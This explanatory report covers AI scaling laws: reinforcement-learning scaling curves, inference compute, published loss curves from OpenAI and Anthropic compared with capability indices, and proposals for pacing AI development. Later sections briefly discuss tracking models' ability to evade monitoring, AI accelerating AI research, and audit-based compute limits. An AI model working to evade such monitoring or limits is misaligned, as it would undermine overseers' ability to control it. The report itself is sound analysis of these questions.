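If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 chips generated solutions and the other 16 updated the model.

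### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they put the RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, at 100,000 hours on older chips, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of attempts that succeeded:

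R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the compute used for RL, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the longest run, the fit gave a ceiling of 0.645 and a B of 1.70. With that steepness, the gain builds up like this:

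| RL compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 10 | 98% |

Both curves flatten eventually, because a pass rate can't rise above 100% and a loss can't fall below the irreducible loss. Well past C_mid, the S-curve also turns into a power law, with the gap to the ceiling shrinking as C^(−B), but the exponent is about ten times as large as in pretraining. By Besiroglu's refit, ten times the pretraining compute removes 34% of the reducible loss. Late in this RL run, ten times the compute would remove about 98% of the remaining gap.

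Nearly all the gain from one RL run therefore falls within a hundredfold range of compute, while pretraining gives small gains over many orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, a developer has to raise the performance ceiling to improve the results much further. The ceiling depends on the model, the training recipe and the problems, all of which a developer can change, whereas the irreducible loss in pretraining depends on the text.

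The early part of a run predicted the rest well. For runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 8,000, and the second half followed it closely. The longest run also closely followed its curve, which they fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended to 100,000. For Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours held until 45,000.

A power law fitted to the first half of the longest run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, so the model would eventually solve every problem. The real curve levelled off near 0.65. When Khatri and colleagues left out more of the early results, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's ceiling stayed at 0.645.

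These forecasts extended to only two to three times the compute covered by the data, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. They also predicted scores on problems from the same collection as the training problems, and they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of training, when scores rise quickly and some recipes behave erratically.

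### What raises the ceiling

The largest reported improvement came from using more precise numbers in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters here because the chips that generate solutions and the chips that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to such mismatches. A different formula for turning rewards into updates also raised the ceiling substantially.

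Larger batches and longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model also raised the ceiling, but without the slow start. Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute. Other choices, including how the algorithm averaged over solutions of different lengths and how it rescaled the rewards, mainly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. Letting the two groups of chips work continuously, rather than wait for each other, also mostly saved time.

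Early results can therefore mislead a developer. Runs with small batches performed better at first and then fell behind. Khatri and colleagues recommend first choosing the recipe with the highest estimated ceiling, then improving its speed.

The distinction between ceiling and speed is less clear in practice. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Most of the resulting ceilings were within 0.02 of each other, which is about how much identical runs varied. Even restoring the old update formula mainly reduced the curve's steepness, from 2.01 to 1.77. Several of the improvements may protect against the same instabilities, so the recipe can do without any one of them. But the extra precision still helped on Llama 4 Scout.

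### Short runs and varied problems

The middle of an S-curve looks almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis, so a short run can't always show whether performance is near a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the two fits were often nearly identical. They then continued training to step 350, bringing total compute to almost twice that of the first 200 steps. A run on math problems alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on math and code bent toward a plateau.

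Both curves predicted math test scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. Meta has also reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model. That trend must eventually break down, because a straight line has no upper limit.

The choice of training problems can matter as much as the compute. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on tasks such as fixing software and using websites. They varied the number of environments (such as a code repository with its tools), the number of tasks, and the number of attempts at each task. For each one, they fitted a power law with a floor to the negative logarithm of the success rate. For an 8-billion-parameter model that fixes software, the exponents imply:

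| What grows tenfold | Exponent | Fall in the reducible part |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.39 | 59% |
| Tasks | 0.24 | 42% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.10 | 21% |

Of the three, extra attempts helped least, although only they greatly increased the number of training tokens. With few environments, adding tasks hardly helped. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task, but the exponents varied, and He and colleagues claim only that the order holds. In one comparison, two runs with the same compute but different mixes of data ended 14 percentage points apart.

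RL outside language modelling also shows regularities like those Hoffmann found. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size and batch size follow power laws in training compute.

### Longer reasoning

A model can use inference compute to reason for longer or to make repeated attempts. *From Approximation to Emergence* also lists searching through partial solutions and checking or ranking finished ones.

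Longer reasoning lets a model work in steps, detect mistakes and go back. RL makes the extra tokens useful. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1 showed that models can develop backtracking and self-checking during RL.

Accuracy typically rises with the logarithm of inference compute. In a chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, a hundred times more inference compute raises the score on AIME, a high-school math competition, from about 20% to 80%. That is 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, or 9 for each doubling. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord found a similar rise for several other models and tests, though he notes that some combinations of model and test rise more slowly or level off below 80%.

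Extra thinking stops improving accuracy sooner on easier tests. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models. On two sets of easier math problems, accuracy levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question, which is about 70,000 tokens for a model of Chinchilla's size. On AIME and the advanced science questions of GPQA, it levelled off at much higher compute. Extra thinking did not help a model solve problems that were too hard for it.

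### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

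A thousand attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one, but only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. This is easy for a program that must pass a set of tests. A business plan has no such tests, so the user might have to choose among the attempts at random, and the chance of picking a good one would still be p, the same as for a single attempt. A majority vote among the attempts helps only if the right answer is the most common one.

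Even a fairly good check may accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the check accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts about one right answer and five wrong ones, so a user who picks one of these at random has about a one-in-six chance of success.

The formula applies to a single problem, so using a benchmark's average success rate for p gives an estimate that is far too high. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the Qwen model solved 3.8% of the problems in a puzzle task called BoxNet on the first attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. It solved only 34%, because it almost never succeeded on most of the problems. When the number of attempts, k, is large, the score depends mainly on how many problems have a success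 rate of about 1/k or higher.

### Why RL depends on pretraining

The same formula shows why RL works poorly on a weak model. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success to learn from. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 15%, and at 10% it is 81%. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which RL stalls at first because rewards are rare, then improves quickly. In this model, RL's final error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so ten times as much data cuts the error by about two-thirds.

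Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the link in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right. After 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they arrived at a joint law:

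score = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref).

L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The fitted function f is higher for models with a lower loss. The slope g is larger for models trained on more tokens, and slightly larger for bigger models. More pretraining therefore gives a higher score at a given amount of RL compute and a larger gain from each tenfold increase in it.

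Pretraining loss predicted how the models ranked after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest. It predicted their scores before RL less well, which suggests that it partly measures potential that RL brings out.

The law also gives a way to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. When the budget is small, almost all of it should go to pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieves little. The best share for RL rises with the budget, from about 20% when the best model size is 50 million parameters to 28% when it is 680 million. The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the number given by Hoffmann's rule.

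Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters. They saved the model at 14 points during pretraining, between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. The versions with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster. The study covers only one model size and one subject. Evidence from leading labs is mostly anecdotal. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the whole reason for scaling models up was that they weren't smart enough for RL from human feedback.

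How tightly pretraining limits RL depends on whether RL teaches a model new methods or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Cheng and colleagues found evidence of both. After RL on math, models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in math. The Qwen model also used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the original model. On BoxNet, RL raised the first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score for 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

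On easy chess puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already tended to play. On hard ones, it brought out some correct moves that the model had almost never produced, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

### The dispute over returns

Ord argues that RL has produced progress with little added compute only because developers started with so little of it. In OpenAI's chart for o1, using 100 times more RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, a slope roughly half that of the curve for inference compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more RL compute.

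Ord then compares both with pretraining, which grew about a hundredfold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, which gives a factor of a million:

| Gain | More pretraining | More inference | More RL |
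|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score from 20% to 80% | No estimate | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One generation of GPT models | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

These are multiples of very different starting amounts. If RL grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded from a chart published by xAI that Grok 4 had reached this equal split in July 2025. More inference compute, by contrast, raises the cost of every answer.

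One possible cause is that RL provides little information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that each token in pretraining can provide up to about 16 bits. In RL, the model may write thousands or millions of tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, which is only one bit of information.

This explains why RL needs so much compute, but it doesn't by itself explain the shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis and keep the same slope. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training continues, which could happen if solutions grow longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times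 more steps.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for Ord's factor of 10,000 is thin, because it comes from a few points on charts whose compute axes have no numbers. Better algorithms can also make the curve steeper. ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as an older standard method in a comparison by Khatri and colleagues, though that comparison used far less compute than OpenAI did.

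Epoch AI also argues that high inference costs don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. The real decline may be slower, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks.

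The two sides disagree less than it seems. Epoch AI accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that more inference is often cheaper for problems a model can already solve. The newest capabilities can become more expensive while the price of older ones falls. How much extra inference it takes to match a given increase in RL is much less certain, because the estimate is based mainly on one company's results on one math competition.

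In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord expects developers to keep scaling pretraining, RL and inference together. He predicts a noticeable slowdown from 2027 rather than in 2026, and thinks new ways of using compute could still appear. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* predicts that the cost of long reasoning will push developers back toward larger pretrained models, which need fewer tokens to reach an answer.

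### Where rewards are hard to define

All of these RL curves come from tasks with a known answer, a set of tests or a clear goal. Developers have no such check for career advice or the choice of a promising research question. They can use human ratings instead, but these are expensive, and raters may prefer an answer that merely sounds convincing. A curve fitted to ratings predicts future ratings, which can keep rising after the advice stops improving.

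Training on checkable tasks doesn't reliably improve performance on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on the same math problems, and on many unrelated tests one model's score rose while the other's fell. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* notes that models trained on human feedback for conversation play chess worse than models closer to their pretrained state. Ord adds that benchmarks are now less representative of a model's other abilities than they used to be, because developers concentrate RL on skills with checkable rewards.

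He and colleagues found that rewarding intermediate steps as well as the final result had the same effect as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts, but they did not derive a scaling law for the quality of rewards. Forecasts are weakest for work that depends on judgement, because such work is hard to check reliably. Without a reliable check, a developer has no trustworthy reward to train on and no score to extrapolate, and a user can't pick out the best of many attempts.

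## Loss and capability in the leading labs' models

AI companies used to keep the losses of their best models secret, so outsiders couldn't check how closely loss correlates with capability at the largest scale. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Anthropic replied with its own curve. Researchers can now compare these losses with the models' scores on a common scale of capability.

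### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can compare models released years apart. Current models get almost everything right on tests that were hard in 2022, while the models of 2022 would score close to zero on today's hard tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks. It uses much the same method as Truong's item response scaling laws, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

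expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve. Epoch AI estimates all of these values together from a large table of scores. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but the fit can still compare two models with no benchmark in common if other models' scores link them. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the same two points for a related index of math problems.

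Take two invented benchmarks with difficulties of 125 and 150, both with a = 0.15:

| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 68% | 5% |
| 140 | 90% | 18% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99% | 82% |

The index uses both an easier and a harder benchmark. The easier one separates the first two models well but scores the last two almost the same, and the reverse is true of the harder one.

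The scale's formula means that ten points multiply the odds of success on these benchmarks by 4.5 wherever a model starts. But the step from 150 to 160 could matter much more or much less in practice than the step from 130 to 140. An index is also limited by its benchmarks. Programming and mathematics weigh heavily in such indices, and developers concentrate RL on both.

AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, covers unreleased Claude models as well as competitors' models, and also puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has built its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), and used it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

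### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI measured these losses on its private code, as it did when checking its forecast of GPT-4's loss. According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI also relied on such code when developing GPT-4.5.

Two summaries of the new figures, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), give the losses below. The last two columns convert them, assuming that the unit is nats per token:

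| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Probability given to the true next token (geometric average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| Model with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Next window that Pachocki describes | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These small differences in loss add up over a passage. For a 100-token function, the model at 0.76 gives the actual code about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does, because e^(100 × 0.23) is about 10¹⁰.

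Pachocki connects particular abilities with these levels. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that a model with a loss of 0.99 could converse fluently and was the basis of the first ChatGPT. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027. He bases these links on observations of one company's models, not on a theory, and the one for 0.68–0.70 is an extrapolation.

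Loss hardly moved for most of this history. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2 had a loss close to GPT-4's almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and then fell steeply.

These figures don't test the scaling laws, because OpenAI plotted loss against release dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the losses lie on the curve extrapolated from smaller models.

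### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan, who also led the 2020 study of scaling laws, answered OpenAI with examples in which loss and capability come apart. oaoage lists them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About equal for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | About equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
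| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Across the three Sonnet models, which Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025, AECI rose by 10 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but ranks only third in capability. It ranks below o3 even though its loss is much lower.

Loss tracks capability more closely if the comparison leaves out the models that OpenAI trained to reason at length. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both conventional chat models, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Kaplan accepts this use of loss and calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

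He concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability. After ordinary further training, a pretrained model with a loss of 0.904 could reach a score of at least 127, and one with a loss of 0.876 at least 137. More RL then raised the 127 to 142.5 and, at nearly the same loss, to 149. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model can be made capable, but a higher loss is poor evidence that it can't be, because the loss doesn't limit how much RL might add.

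The bound is a rule of thumb. It rests on only two chat models, and careless post-training could leave a good pretrained model less useful than its loss suggests. Shen and colleagues found that a lower loss makes RL more productive in chess, but the figures don't show whether the same is true of the leading labs' models. A direct test would be to give GPT-4.5 the same RL as o3 and compare the results.

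Loss and capability improve together in Anthropic's newest models. The company's loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores clearly above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) explains that the two companies' curves can be compared only by shape, not by height, because each company uses its own code and units.

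### Less compute than outsiders assumed

On the day Anthropic published its curve, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used far less compute than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers RL as well as pretraining.

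By Besiroglu's refitted formula, 10²⁶ FLOP is the right amount of compute to train a model with about a trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, used five times as much. Ranking models by training compute would therefore put Grok 4 above most of the Claude models Anthropic released a year later.

This makes compute a weak guide when recipes differ, but it doesn't contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute for one recipe at a time. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow, but says compute remains an important foundation for AI development.

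In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement about "most" models is compatible with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If they did, the best models may still depend on very large runs.

Governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Anthropic described a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on the safety of advanced AI. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes its training is more efficient.

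backslashN sees a larger problem for international agreements. Some proposals would let researchers publish better algorithms freely, on the theory that inspectors could watch every computing cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may be enough.

### A break in the loss but not in ECI

METR looked at how fast OpenAI's loss had fallen. Cotra and Denain plotted the losses by release date, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model, and fitted two connected straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the first rate and less than five months at the second.

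The factor of seven is uncertain because OpenAI published only 13 models, few of them from after the break. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

Surprisingly, neither ECI nor METR's own index accelerates at the same time. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its AECI is 10 points higher. If every 0.028 drop in loss raised AECI by 10 points, pretraining alone would have added roughly 8 points a year before February 2026 and 56 a year afterwards. This ratio comes from a single pair of models, which also differed in their later training. But even if it were several times too high, the acceleration should have been visible.

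ECI growth had sped up earlier, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI found that scores jumped when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and that these models then improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. When loss later began to fall faster, capability growth did not speed up with it.

### What could explain the break

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining and then caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming together. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another large training run. Two years of ordinary improvements and a stock of unused compute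 would then have shown up in the loss curve almost at once. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but argues that it should be the default unless another proves better.

A rough estimate supports this. The compute needed for a given drop in loss depends on the irreducible loss, which is unknown for OpenAI's code. If it were 0.3, going from 0.904 to 0.76 would remove 24% of the reducible loss. With the exponents of the refitted formula, that would take about 5 times the compute, or an equally large gain in efficiency. If the irreducible loss were 0.5, it would take about 12 times. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so two years of postponed growth would be a factor of 25. The exponents come from general text and may differ for code, but the drop doesn't seem too large for ordinary causes to explain.

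GPT-4.5 also fits this account. It was an unusually large model and, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, had a similar loss to the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore reach that level before 2026 by training a bigger model, but it didn't build its next products on one.

A more consequential possibility is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Evaluators with access to internal data estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

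In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what follows if METR is right. More capable models would do more of the research, which would lead to still more capable models. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. He also now thinks progress is more likely to keep accelerating after that point, but his view on this changed less because it depends on how much each round of research adds when compute stays fixed.

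In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separates the ECI trend by company and offers a different reading of Anthropic's acceleration. The 2024 break comes from OpenAI's models, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled. Anthropic's models show no similar change in 2024, but their rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling. If reasoning had doubled the speed of the whole field and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the best models would now improve four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's doubling may be the same gain from large-scale RL, arriving a year later.

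This argument needs fewer assumptions than one that gives each company a separate cause, but the Sonnet models complicate it. Their scores were already rising by about 15 points a year at constant loss in 2024 and early 2025, so Anthropic was getting gains from later training well before its supposed breakthrough. Two companies' curves could also bend by the same factor for different reasons.

A larger model could also explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of AECI scores, in which the recent trend is about 29 points a year. The points fit quite well with a one-time jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had rejected a jump alone, but not this combination, under which AI assistance would explain less of the speed-up.

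Timing also makes AI assistance less likely to be the main cause of OpenAI's loss. According to estimates gw cites, large training runs usually take three or four months, so a model released in February 2026 needed a finished recipe by about the autumn of 2025. The research agents available while OpenAI developed it were weaker than those of late 2026. Research agents may have contributed more to the later models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

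Toby Ord raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The small size alone probably didn't create the break, since every model predicts the same tokens and a lucky choice of passages would help them all. A change in the training data could create it. If newer models trained on more code that resembled OpenAI's, their loss on this set would fall faster than on other text.

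The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also have exaggerated the break. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction. The same total uncertainty is then spread over fewer tokens, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 on the old scale. In that case OpenAI made progress between 2023 and 2024 that the chart doesn't show, and the early part of the curve should be steeper. This would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

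Anthropic's loss curve also appears to steepen in 2026 and comes from different code, so the break in OpenAI's curve is less likely to be purely an artefact. METR thinks the bend is less clear in Anthropic's curve partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits gw's explanation that OpenAI was catching up, since Anthropic had not fallen behind and had less to catch up on. Catching up probably explains most of the break in OpenAI's loss, although the published figures can't rule out a contribution from AI research assistance or from the test set.

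### Why ECI did not bend too

None of these explanations accounts for the steady rise of ECI in 2026. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, meaning the reasoning and attempts they write before a final answer. METR presents their note, which Techkoll summarises, as a hypothesis with less review than its full reports. Pretraining loss doesn't measure how well a model uses these tokens, because it scores the prediction of existing text. Pachocki says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Models that use output tokens well do score higher on ECI and MCI, since both let models use them flexibly.

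Suppose better use of tokens added 12 points to a company's score in 2025 and lower loss added 3. If the two contributions swapped in 2026, the score would rise by 15 points in both years, but the loss would fall much faster in 2026. METR's researchers think the balance between the two contributions has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

One Epoch AI result fits this idea. An index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, so they have fewer ways to benefit from extra work. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models arrived, and developers may not have trained for such tasks. A better test would give old and new models the same low limit on output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, scores under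 that limit should follow the loss more closely and rise faster after February 2026.

A better pretrained model needs new reinforcement learning before it reaches its potential, so some of the gain could appear in later releases. There may also be progress that the index's benchmarks don't measure.

### Loss as a shared limit

The two companies published their curves as part of an argument about slowing AI down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading developers to pace their progress together, which raised the question of how to measure pace. Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a specified milestone.

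Supporters see loss as a better quantity to limit than training compute because it falls whether the gain comes from algorithms, data or a larger run, while a compute limit doesn't restrict better algorithms. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus called loss much better than compute alone for this reason, though not necessarily the right measure. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, described it as a natural quantity to track and limit. Developers can also measure loss before RL begins, when they still have time to decide what to do with the model.

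Kaplan welcomes the data but sees three problems with basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't capture gains from RL, so a company could go from GPT-4o's capability to o3's without coming closer to the limit. Companies could also shift their measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. A developer close to the limit could leave out code that resembles the test set and add it in a later stage of training. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies to work more on RL, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

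Loss gives a lower bound on a model's capability, but regulators need an upper bound to keep models below a dangerous level. Loss is better suited to triggering closer inspection, since a model with a very low loss probably has strong abilities or could soon acquire them. Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements alongside loss, so the disagreement is partly about how much weight loss should carry.

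Choosing the limit would also be hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. A limit of 0.70 would therefore rest on a guess about what a model at 0.69 could do. Each company would also need its own limit until the companies agreed on a common test text and a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

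Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability together with models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. oaoage reports that Anthropic intends to share such data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures cover more of what people worry about than loss does, but they are harder to define, and capability tests have to be replaced when they become too easy for newer models.

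In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the compute used to make models more capable, instead of limiting capability itself. Companies would log what every chip is used for, and each would cut the share used for this work. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%. They argue that thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. The limit would cover RL and algorithm research as well as pretraining, so a company could not avoid it by moving work between them. It would not hold the pace of progress constant, however, because the remaining 20% of compute would achieve more each year as methods improved.

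## From single answers to long tasks

Most of the scores discussed so far measure how often a model gets a single answer right, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to fix a software bug. The length of the tasks an agent can finish also depends on how errors accumulate and whether the agent detects them.

### Small gains per step

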